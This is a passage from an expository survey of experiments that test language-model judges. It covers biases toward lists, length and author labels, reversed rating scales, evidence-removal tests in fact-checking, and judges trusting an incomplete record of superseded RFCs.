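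The main difficulty in changing an answer's style is keeping its substance the same. An answer might explain that a van's brakes failed because the fluid was old and a hose had cracked. Putting those two causes in a list changes only the style, but a language model told to write a thorough list may add a third cause. A judge that then prefers the rewritten answer may be right to do so. People therefore need to compare each rewritten answer with the original and check that no information was added or lost.

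Any rewrite will reverse some verdicts, so the test needs a neutral rewrite as a control, one that changes the wording without adding the feature under test. These invented results for 100 pairs show why the control is needed.

| What the judge reads the second time | Reversed verdicts |
|---|---|
| The identical text | 5 |
| A neutral rewrite | 12 |
| A rewrite as a list | 28 |

Without the first two rows, an experimenter would attribute all 28 reversals to the list format, although about 12 would probably have happened after any rewrite. If the judge prefers lists, most reversals should also favour the answer rewritten as a list.

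Equivalence is easier to check in code, because an experimenter can run both versions. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues ask whether models that judge code respond to variable names, comments and formatting, which don't affect whether a program works.

### Web pages on disputed questions

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on real web pages. Its dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with pages that answer yes or no. The pages differ in their facts and styles of argument, which include appeals to authority. Wan and colleagues analysed which features swayed the models, partly by editing the pages. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people find important, such as scientific references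 and a neutral tone.

Whether this counts as following the evidence depends on what made a page relevant. A page that reports a trial of aspartame in cancer patients is relevant to the question in a way that a page about the price of sweeteners isn't. But relevance alone doesn't favor either answer, since a page arguing yes can be as relevant as one arguing no. A sentence saying that a page addresses the link between aspartame and cancer provides 0 decibans of evidence, because an author can add it as easily to a false page as to a true one. A model that gives a page more weight because of that sentence is responding to presentation.

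Scientific references are a harder case because they aren't purely a matter of style. Readers can look them up, which makes inventing a claim riskier, so a real reference may deserve some weight. A model that ignores references may be missing evidence. Wan and colleagues suggest that models may need different training to judge more as humans do.

In later work, models used some signs of credibility and ignored others. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally sided with government agencies over social media users, yet Qwen3.8-27B ignored two witnesses' track records, which were much better evidence of who was right. The signs a model uses seem to vary with the model and the material, and they aren't reliably the ones that deserve weight.

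### Lists, length and tone

Most rewriting tests start from a list of suspected biases. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) named 12 and built CALM, a system that automatically rewrites material to test for each. In *Auditing the Judge*, Koo, Jung and colleagues (2026) instead identified biases from data. They collected cases in which people and models disagreed about which answer was better, and looked for features that could explain the disagreement. To measure the strength of each feature, they edited the input in cases where people and models agreed and recorded how the verdicts shifted.

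Disagreement with people doesn't by itself prove that a model is biased, because it may differ from them for many reasons, including a better grasp of the subject. The edits are a better test of bias. The judge agreed with people before the edit, so a reversal moves it away from the human choice, unless the edit changed which answer is better.

The researchers, from Microsoft and Yonsei University, drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*. It gives these average reversal rates:

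| Feature | Mean reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The average for all five features is about 16% by the article's own figures. Its subheading gives that average as 28.6%, which is the rate for lists alone. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after answers were turned into comprehensive lists. In separate cases, it reversed 36.6% when an answer's length changed.

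The two features at the top of the table are also the hardest to add without adding content, because making a list comprehensive almost always requires new items and focusing an answer on implementation almost always requires new steps. How much of the 28.6% is bias therefore depends on how closely the rewritten answers kept to the originals. A professional tone is closer to pure presentation. The two lowest rates, for jargon and narrative, are within the 2 to 9% of verdicts that leading models change on identical input, according to *Jagged Judges*, so these features may have had no effect.

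Koo and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no retraining. It uses regression to estimate how much each feature contributes to the verdicts, then subtracts that contribution, much as *DIAL* does with position. This corrected about 31.8% of the shifts the features had caused.

Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, have improved more on position bias than on style bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from five 2026 language-model judges, but all five had a bias related to length. When a rewrite changed the emotional tone, 90% of the variation in reversals depended on the item, so some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Either those items are hard for any model, or the rewrites changed more than the tone. Only human judgments of the same items could settle which, according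 to the paper.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) avoids much of this problem by adding the same generic padding to the answers, which can't contain information about any particular question. The bias score was 0.547 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models, so better judges were less swayed but not immune. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tested 12 biases, likewise found strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several of them.

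Not every judge prefers longer answers. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, measured preferences for longer answers on a scale where 0 is neutral. Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a preference for shorter answers. Soumik also ran a sensitivity test, which most rewriting experiments lack. Soumik cut some answers short to check that the judges could still recognise when length mattered, and all five preferred the complete answer 88 to 100% of the time.

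Formatting had a larger effect than length in the same experiments. Style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 and mostly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose, while position bias was at most 0.04. The dataset includes style pairs in both orders to counterbalance the effect of position.

A preference for bullet points can be reasonable when the question is which answer is better overall, because a clear layout may be part of what makes an answer good, and people like it too. Starting from human disagreement, as Koo and colleagues did, helps here because it directs attention to features that influence the models more than they influence people. When the question is which answer is correct, layout should have no influence, so no comparison with people is needed.

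### Names on the answers

An experimenter can change the author label on an answer without changing its text, which avoids the problem of making two versions equivalent. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), three judges scored texts that carried different author labels. In the first study, Anthropic's judge scored texts 0.279 higher when they carried a rival company's label, while Google's scored them 0.175 lower. In the second study, which used 30 writing tasks, judges scored texts higher under human names than under the names of language models.

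The second study also separates a label effect from self-preference. With a neutral label, the judges tended to score texts by models from their own family higher than expected, although Claude Sonnet scored its own family's texts lower. A neutral label doesn't indicate who wrote the text, so this preference must come from the text itself. Hiding the names would therefore remove the label effect but not the self-preference.

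*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used pairs of summaries of the same document, both written by the same language model. Two people compared the summaries for 100 documents. One called 94 of the pairs ties, and the other called 92 ties. Five small open models judged 1,000 pairs under four conditions. In one, the summaries had no labels. In another, labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences. A third condition swapped those labels, and the last used placebo badges that looked credible but carried no information. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1.

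| Judge | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as the model's | Labels swapped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Tapwal and colleagues describe this as anchoring on labels, but although the labels clearly changed the verdicts, their meaning had little influence. On average, adding either set of labels raised the share for summary 1 by 36 to 42 points, while swapping them made a difference of only 6 points. A judge that favoured language models over older programs would have switched to summary 2 when the labels changed places, and none did. An experiment with only the first set of labels would have looked like strong evidence that the judges favoured language models. It is unclear why the same summary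 gained both times, since Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order of presentation.

### Reversing the rating scale

A judge that scores answers one at a time usually works from a rubric in which 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor. Making 1 excellent and 5 very poor changes nothing about the answer or the standard. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven judges score the same material on both scales, then converted the reversed scores with

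converted score = 6 − reversed score

When a judge rates the same summary on two scales from 1 to 5, with 5 the best score on the first and 1 the best on the second, subtracting the second score from 6 makes the two comparable. A judge that finds the summary excellent writes 5 on the first scale and 1 on the second, which converts to 5, so the scores agree. A judge that writes 4 for anything decent, whatever the number means, writes 4 on both scales. The second 4 converts to 2, so the scores disagree.

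Some scores would differ even without reversing the scale, so Kim and colleagues also ran the ordinary scale twice. The table shows how often two scores matched exactly on SummEval, the collection of machine-written summaries. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

| Judge | Same scale twice | Scale reversed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
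| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 points |

Reversing the scale lowered Gemma's agreement four times as much as GPT-5.4's. Their figures in the middle column are similar, but Gemma started higher because it almost always gives the same answer again on the ordinary scale. Across five collections, reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and collection, and in 30 of them the drop was more than 2 points.

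Extra noise explains little of the gap between the ordinary and reversed scales. The reversed scale could be harder to use, which would make its scores noisier, so Kim and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o-mini on a subset of the summaries. Two runs agreed 90.2% of the time on the ordinary scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but runs on different scales agreed only 65.0% of the time.

The numbers may not be the only cause of the effect. If a rubric lists the scores from 1 to 5, reversing their meanings also moves "excellent" from the bottom of the list to the top, and the judges in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* favoured certain positions in a list of scores. Printing the list in the opposite order, while keeping each number's meaning, would show how much of the effect comes from position alone.

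For six of the seven judges, reversal did the most damage to scores for coherence or relevance and the least to scores for consistency. Consistency depends on whether the source text supports the summary's claims, and Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check an answer against something outside it. For the seventh judge, GPT-5.4, reversal did the most damage to consistency scores.

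Scoring each answer on both the ordinary scale and the reversed one, then averaging the scores, is like judging a pair in both orders. Averaging improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, though by small amounts, and agreement with the correct or preferred answer in 17 of 21. Part of that gain may be unrelated to the scale's direction, because averaging any two runs reduces random error and half-points break ties between answers. A fair test would compare this average with the average of two runs on the ordinary scale.

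The choice of scale can also change how a judge ranks systems. When GPT-4o-mini judged the 2,780 responses in BiGGen-Bench, its rankings on the two scales had a correlation of only 0.286, where 1 means the same order. For five of the other six judges, the correlation was 1.

**Spelling mistakes.** A test with misspelled text also needs to account for how much a judge's verdicts vary when it sees the same text again. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) studies judges that decide whether a response leans toward A, toward B or toward neither. It compares each judge's verdicts on the noisy and clean versions of a response. Noise can change a verdict from "neither" to A or B, from A or B to "neither", or from one side to the other.

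A single verdict on the correctly spelled response can't factor out the judge's inconsistency, though the paper uses it as a baseline for that purpose. A judge that answers "neither" 90% of the time at random, and A otherwise, would change its verdict on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of responses even if the spelling stayed perfect. Half of those changes would be from "neither" to A, fabricating a bias, and half would be from A to "neither", erasing one. The paper's main test checks for a departure from that even split, which random inconsistency would not produce. If fabricated biases clearly outnumber erased ones, the misspellings are the likely cause.

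### Writing down the evidence first

Making the judge record the evidence before it chooses might keep labels and style from swaying its verdict. Two experiments on this idea led to nearly opposite conclusions.

Tapwal and colleagues call their version Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, without changing them, and the scores determine the verdict. A milder version only tells the judge to consider the four criteria before deciding. The table gives the average share of ties across the five judges.

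| Labels | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Locked notes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76% | 89% |
| Summary 1 labelled as the model's | 0% | 14% | 89% |
| Swapped | 0% | 14% | 89% |
| Placebo | 0% | 16% | 89% |

With locked notes, the labels had almost no effect. Considering the criteria without locking notes helped only when there were no labels. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, it did worse than a direct verdict. The share of verdicts favoring the padded summary rose by 9 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 11 for direct verdicts and at most 2 with locked notes.

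The human check confirmed that a tie was the right answer for most of these pairs. But a judge that called every pair a tie would have done even better, so the result shows invariance but not whether the judge can detect real differences.

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested sensitivity on 1,500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged each pair in both orders under four procedures. In the structured procedure, the judge lists criteria and evidence and gives its verdict in the same request. In the evidence lock, the judge writes this record in one request and gives its verdict in a second, which contains the record but neither the question nor the answers. The pointwise lock makes a separate record for each answer before the final request. The table shows agreement with the human preference, followed by the share of verdicts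 that changed when the answers swapped places.

| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% / 11% | 75.8% / 8% |
| Structured | 76.0% / 9% | 75.6% / 8% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% / 19% | 70.0% / 16% |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% / 19% | 69.2% / 13% |

Asking for evidence did no harm, but replacing the answers with the written record did, in all three of Singh's datasets. A written record can omit the point that decides the case. If one answer adds up a bill wrongly and the notes describe it as a clear calculation, a model that sees only the notes cannot detect the mistake. A separate model checked Claude's explanations against the reasons people had given and found the decisive reason in 73% of them under the standard procedure and 65% with the evidence lock.

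Only Singh's lock removes the original texts. Tapwal and colleagues tell the judge to use only its notes, but their prompt template still includes the document and both summaries, so the judge can go back to them. Singh points out that his lock also adds a request and freezes the record, in addition to removing the answers. Including both the record and the answers in the second request would show whether removing the answers causes the loss.

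A tie is also nearly always right for Tapwal and colleagues' pairs but always wrong for Singh's, where people had preferred one of the answers. If writing notes makes a judge more cautious about picking a winner, this would count as robustness in the first experiment and as error in the second. Singh's judges can't have become nearly as cautious as Tapwal and colleagues', because they agreed with people at least 67% of the time and so called ties in at most a third of cases. But 5% more ties would be enough to cause most of the loss from the evidence lock.

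The judges also differed. Tapwal and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which labels easily swayed, while Singh used much stronger models and no misleading labels. A better comparison would put labels on pairs where people clearly prefer one answer, and keep both answers in the final request. Singh recommends keeping the record alongside the answers as an aid for auditing. A simpler protection against labels is to remove the names before the judge reads anything.

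## Taking evidence away: fact-checking and citations to replaced documents

A verdict based on the evidence should change when the evidence is removed. Suppose a clerk blames the van after reading both witness statements. If someone then takes both statements out of the file, the clerk should answer "cannot tell". A clerk who still blames the van may remember the accident from the local paper, think that vans are usually to blame, or have found a hint in the rest of the file. This removal test measures sensitivity, because taking the evidence away changes the correct verdict.

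The idea is older than language-model judges. In 2018, researchers applied it to natural language inference, a task in which a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise is the evidence, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough. Yet classifiers given only the hypotheses did far better than chance on widely used datasets. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the answer, such as words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. In later experiments, large language models often beat chance on multiple-choice tests when given the answer options without the questions.

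A predictor of this kind is called a partial-input baseline, and it shows how much of a score a judge could get without the evidence. The next section uses one to check how well surface features predict a benchmark's labels. The baseline does not show that a particular judge takes this shortcut, so to test that, the experimenter has to remove the evidence from the judge's own input.

### Three hundred claims without their evidence

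Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested models with and without the relevant evidence on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Annotators had written questions and answers that bear on each claim. In the full version, the judge read these mixed with questions and answers written for other claims, usually eight passages in all. In the withheld version, every passage came from another claim. The judge could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information", and was told to use only the passages, not its memory. The table shows how often two open models gave a verdict other than "not enough information".

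| | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Decided with the evidence | 203 of 300 | 146 of 300 |
| Of these, match the reference verdict | 75% | 81% |
| Decided without the evidence | 43 of 300 | 21 of 300 |
| Of these, match the reference verdict | 63% | 81% |
| Same decided verdict in both versions | 33 | 17 |

Most of the verdicts depended on the evidence. When the evidence was missing, the smaller judge repeated 33 of its 203 decided verdicts, and the larger one repeated 17 of 146.

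The remaining verdicts were too accurate to be guesses. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted ones and 45 of each of the other two kinds. A judge that assigned "supported" and "refuted" without regard to the claim would match the reference 35% of the time, or on about 15 of the 43 claims and 7 of the 21. The actual judges matched it on 27 and 17. The larger judge's decided verdicts were 81% accurate both with and without the evidence, so their accuracy alone would not show that the evidence was gone.

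Measured by odds, the two judges responded equally to the evidence, and the larger one was more reluctant to decide. Removing the evidence cut the smaller judge's odds of deciding from 203:97 to 43:257 and the larger judge's from 146:154 to 21:279, both by a factor of about 12.5. The larger judge decided less often both with and without evidence, so the fact that it decided half as often without evidence doesn't show that it pays more attention to the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues reach a similar view without this calculation and give an example of the reluctance. One claim named two men who got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smaller judge accepted this as support, as the annotators had, while the larger one answered "not enough information".

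These figures come from one run per judge at temperature 0, using compressed versions of the models with reasoning switched off. The order of the passages also affects the verdicts. When the smaller judge was given the full version five times with the passages reshuffled, it gave the same verdict all five times on only 200 of the 300 claims.

### Where the remaining verdicts came from

The claims are real and the fact-checks are public, so a model may have learned the answer in training. The model is told not to use memorised knowledge, but that knowledge may still affect its verdict.

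**Cues in the claim.** A claim's wording, speaker or date can suggest an answer, as the hypotheses did in 2018. The smaller judge answered "refuted" in 32 of its 43 verdicts. This could reflect a general tendency to call fact-checked claims false, since about three in five claims in the whole of AVeriTeC are. But a tendency that applied equally to every claim couldn't explain the accuracy, because calling every claim refuted would match only 35% of the references. For cues to explain it, they would have to differ between true and false claims.

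For each claim, the researchers picked replacement passages from other claims that shared many of its words, so that the passages would at least be on a related topic. Some of these passages may settle the claim. For example, one claim in the sample is that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, and a passage written for another claim about Kenya's economy could easily give the true share. A judge that used it would be following the evidence correctly, so Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat the 43 and 21 verdicts as errors.

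The published test can't separate these explanations, but additional versions could.

| Input | Stored knowledge | Cues in the claim | Leftover evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real claim, passages from other claims | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Real claim, no passages | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Invented claim in the same style, no passages | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

If the smaller judge still decided about 43 claims with no passages, leftover evidence would explain little. If it also decided hardly any invented claims, stored knowledge would be the most likely source of its decisions. The experiment on copied news reports ruled out stored knowledge in the same way, by using invented people.

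The text left after the evidence is removed can also mislead models. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which two models propose quotations for or against a claim and a third checks what each quotation establishes. A verdict requires at least one accepted quotation, so it looks well grounded. With the evidence withheld and the 9B model in every role, the procedure still decided 38 claims. One was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The remaining passages included an unrelated item about a statement released by a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it as refuting the claim, and the checker accepted the quotation. The single judges of both sizes correctly declined to decide this claim. Requiring a genuine quotation therefore doesn't ensure that the quoted text is about the claim.

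### Supplying the source instead of removing it

The removal test can also be run in reverse, by first withholding the source from the judge and then supplying it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved passages and in which people marked the errors. A user had asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages did not include this information. A judge given only this answer flagged no errors in three runs. When also given the passages, the same judge identified a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in the first one.

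Three models with very different prices, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then judged 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a model flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The low scores without the document suggest that stored knowledge and cues helped little on this material.

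Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 166 RAGTruth answers, giving it every combination of three inputs: the user's question, the source, and a list of requirements that defined what counts as an error. They then computed each input's Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding that input, taken over every order in which the three can be added. The source accounted for the whole gain in recall (the share of marked errors that the judge found), which was 0.322. The list of requirements reduced false complaints the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. The question improved neither.

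This separation of effects is less certain than it sounds, because the figure of 0.322 comes from a later analysis restricted to the language model. The analysis the researchers had committed to in advance included a fourth factor, whether the judge was a language model or a small program that checks if one text follows from another. The prediction failed in that analysis, where the source's share of the recall gain was only 0.105 and the choice of judge accounted for 0.181. This happened because the small program calls every statement unsupported when it has no source, so it flags every real error but also reports more than nine false ones in each correct answer.

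Recall by itself can rise without any use of the evidence, as a control with the wrong source shows.

| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another answer's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92% | 7.5 |

Giving the judge another answer's source raised recall about half as much as giving it the right source, although the wrong source contained nothing about the answer under review. With the wrong source, the judge complained more, and some of the extra complaints identified real errors. Only the right source also reduced false complaints. The recall figures also depend on how loosely complaints are matched to marked errors. On a larger set of RAGTruth answers, the source raised recall by 0.263 under a lenient rule but lowered it by 0.028 under a strict one. The strict rule credited the judge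 for quoting the faulty words even if its complaint was about something else. The result on the 1,100 claims is firmer because it doesn't require this matching.

Kumar and colleagues also removed parts of the source. The three sentences closest in content to each statement made up 11% of the text. Given only these sentences, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% from the full source. Given only the other 89%, it made nearly three times as many false complaints. Removing just the relevant sentences is a sharper test than removing the whole source, because the judge still has most of the text.

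In another of their experiments, a judge without any source did better when it wasn't shown the question either. It wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and mark down anything that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so stored knowledge is only a possible cause of the extra errors.

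### A citation to a standard no longer in force

Removing a whole document from a judge's input is easy to notice because the input gets shorter, but in practice evidence often goes missing from inside a source that looks complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes its standards as numbered documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments). Its official index records whether a new RFC replaces an old one or only updates part of it, leaving the old one in force.

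For example, RFC 6312, published in July 2011, gives advice on moving mobile networks to IPv6, a newer form of internet addressing. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later, with the same title and abstract. The judge reads the question of which document specifies this subject as of 1 October 2026, and an answer that cites RFC 6312. It also sees both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, except for any sentence in the abstracts that mentions the replacement. It has to decide whether the answer is valid on that date and, if not, say why.

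A judge could reject this answer for bad reasons, so each of the 48 faulty citations comes with three correct answers.

| Answer | What it cites | Correct verdict | Judge that gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, after its replacement | Reject | One that accepts everything |
| Control | The new document, on the same date | Accept | One that rejects everything |
| Date control | The old document, before the new one existed | Accept | One that rejects old documents without comparing dates |
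| Decoy | An older document that a newer one only updated | Accept | One that rejects any document with a newer neighbour |

A pilot showed why the date control is needed. Given the texts, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as the leading models, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those rejections to 5. A fault counts as caught only if the judge gives as its reason that a later document replaced the cited one. This rule matters because Gemini 3.1 Pro, given both texts, objected to 22 of the 48 controls, but never because the document was out of date.

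In most versions of the test, the judge also receives one line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. We can learn little about the judges from this, because a lookup in the record catches all 48 without reading the texts. Shah and colleagues therefore deleted 24 of the 48 links at random. The record then wrongly listed those 24 documents as "in force", so a lookup would catch none of their faults. The texts were unchanged, so a judge that read them could still notice the problem.

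The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught, followed by how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly rejected as out of date.

| Judge | Texts only | Record, "in force" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
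| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

For these faults, the judges did much worse with an incomplete record than with no record at all. Every judge missed faults that it had caught without the record, and none caught any new ones. The judges raised no objection to almost all of the faults they missed, including all 23 that Gemini missed.

The effect also occurs when the line is true. When it accurately read "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught 6 faults, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none. No model did reliably better than it had when the line read "in force".

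Stored knowledge probably helped catch some of the faults when the texts were available. In the pilot, Gemini saw only the citation and still gave the right reason for 11 of 24 faults, and it made no such complaint about the date controls. If it remembered those replacements, it probably followed the record line over both its memory and the texts.

### What the warning restored

The warning said that the record was incomplete and that a document it listed as in force might have been replaced. With this warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught nearly everything they had caught from the texts, and Claude returned to its earlier total of 17. Claude had lost only eight catches, and its recovery is not statistically significant after correcting for the twelve comparisons. Gemma recovered 5 of the 13 catches it had lost.

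The warning also brought back the false alarms. On the decoys, the record correctly listed the older document as in force, which had prevented 6 mistakes by Gemini and 8 by GPT-5.5. With the warning, both made the same number of mistakes as they had without a record. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges stopped relying on the record and relied on the texts instead, rather than weighing one against the other for each document.

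But the judges could hardly have avoided this, because the line for a decoy is the same as the line for a fault with a missing link. A judge that trusts the line less therefore becomes more willing to reject both. A judge can tell the two apart only by the texts, and the judges' readings of the texts already included those false alarms. Weighing the sources item by item would help only where the texts show stronger signs of replacement in some cases than in others.

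Whether the warning is worth adding depends on how many documents in the collection have been replaced by newer ones and how many have only been updated by them. Across all 48 faults and 48 decoys, the warning raised Gemini's catches from 25 to 46 but also caused 6 false alarms. If the updated documents had outnumbered the replaced ones ten to one, the same rates would have produced about 60 false alarms for 21 extra catches.

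### Is it a mistake to trust an official record?

The judges had a record with an official-sounding heading and no hint that anything was missing. The right weight for the line "in force", in the decibans used earlier, depends on *g*, the share of replacements that the record omits. A replaced document gets the line with probability *g*, and a document still in force always gets it, so the likelihood ratio for replacement is *g*. The line counts 20 decibans against replacement if the record omits 1% of replacements, but only 3 if it omits half, as in this test.

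The texts also provide some evidence. Given only the texts, Gemini rejected 43 of 48 replaced documents and 6 of 48 decoys as out of date. A rejection is about 7.2 times as likely for a replaced document as for a decoy, which amounts to 8.6 decibans of evidence. If we start from even odds and assume that the gaps are random, the two sources of evidence combine as follows.

| Share of replacements the record omits | Probability of replacement, given an objection from the texts and the line "in force" |
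|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 78% |

If the record is nearly complete, a judge should accept the cited document even when the texts look suspicious. It should side with the texts only if more than about one replacement in seven is missing from the record. Passing the 24 faults was therefore reasonable given what the judges had been told, but wrong for the record they actually had. The warning changed what they had been told, and three of the four responded sensibly. Shah and colleagues agree that trusting the record is defensible, but offer two other explanations. The short, explicit line may be more prominent than the abstracts, or the judge may treat it as part of the question. Prominence fits the results less well, because the line was just as short and explicit in the versions with a warning or a note.

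The judges' failure to mention the conflict is harder to defend. A judge that decides to go by the record can still point out that a newer document with the same title and abstract appears alongside the cited one. The judges had no obvious way to report this, so the researchers added another reason to the list, that the record and the evidence disagree. Gemini then gave this reason for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini had evidently noticed many of the conflicts it had not reported before. For the other three, the missing option was not the main cause. The judges also rarely gave the new reason for correct answers, so adding it to a judge's instructions should cause few false alarms, at least for Gemini.

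When the judges detect replacements from the texts, they may rely partly on a shortcut, the resemblance between the old and new documents. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the two documents had nearly the same title, and each judge caught between 29 and 33 of those faults. Among the 15 pairs with different titles, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. No judge rejected a decoy whose titles differed. Resemblance is good evidence in this collection, because new RFCs usually repeat much of the abstract of the ones they replace and updates usually don't. It may be less reliable elsewhere, since an amendment to a contract may look nothing like the contract. Some of the rejected decoys were new versions of a protocol, where a reader could fairly prefer the newer document.

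The sample is small. A second random deletion of 24 links, half of which were also in the first, gave similar results. Gemini fell from 22 catches to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0. Together, the two deletions cover 36 different links, which is enough to establish the drop, because every change for every judge went in the same direction, but not enough to rank the judges. In the pilot, which deleted a different set of links, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts, which would have made it seem almost unaffected.

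### Verdicts for one side when the evidence supports both

When part of the evidence supports a claim and part refutes it, the verdict should be "conflicting", and removing either part should change the verdict to match the part that remains. A model that already picks a side when given both parts is, in effect, ignoring one of them.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured how often this happens on 150 AVeriTeC claims that annotators had labelled as conflicting. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence includes a refutation for healthy people and a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models read both and ruled "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

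Four newer judges, tested individually, ruled for one side on between 21.3% (Mistral Small 4) and 48.0% (gpt-oss-120b) of these claims. GPT-5.6 Terra did so on 29.3%. The instructions should have kept these rates low, because they described when to answer "conflicting", told the judge not to pick a side in such cases, and gave three worked examples that all ended in that verdict. When the instructions only named the four possible verdicts, the rates rose to 59.3%–64.4%.

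More searching can't correct these verdicts, because the judge already had the evidence for both sides. But the problem may not be specific to conflicting evidence, since the judges also ruled for one side on claims labelled as having too little evidence. On a second, constructed dataset, three of the four did so more often than on the conflicting claims. This resembles the verdicts that remained when Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the evidence, and it suggests a general tendency to avoid verdicts that favour neither side. The comparison is imprecise, since only 35 AVeriTeC claims were labelled as having too little evidence.

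Some of the judges could recognise the conflict. Xu asked all four in a separate request whether the evidence was materially two-sided, and two answered reliably enough to use. Those two said yes for about two thirds of the mixed claims on which they had ruled for one side, and for fewer than 12% of the claims on which a one-sided verdict was correct. As with the witnesses' track records, a model could identify something in the file that had not affected its verdict.

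Having the judge break the evidence down before ruling lowered the rate of one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges, but it corrected only about half of those verdicts. In the rest, the judges set out the evidence themselves and still ruled for one side. Most of the strongest judge's improvement came with more errors of the opposite kind, in which it called one-sided evidence conflicting. All of these rates also depend on AVeriTeC's labels. Its annotators agreed substantially on verdicts overall, but nobody has published how well they agreed on which claims have conflicting evidence. Xu began an independent check of those labels but did not finish it.

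## Small edits to scientific claims: does the judge notice a real change?

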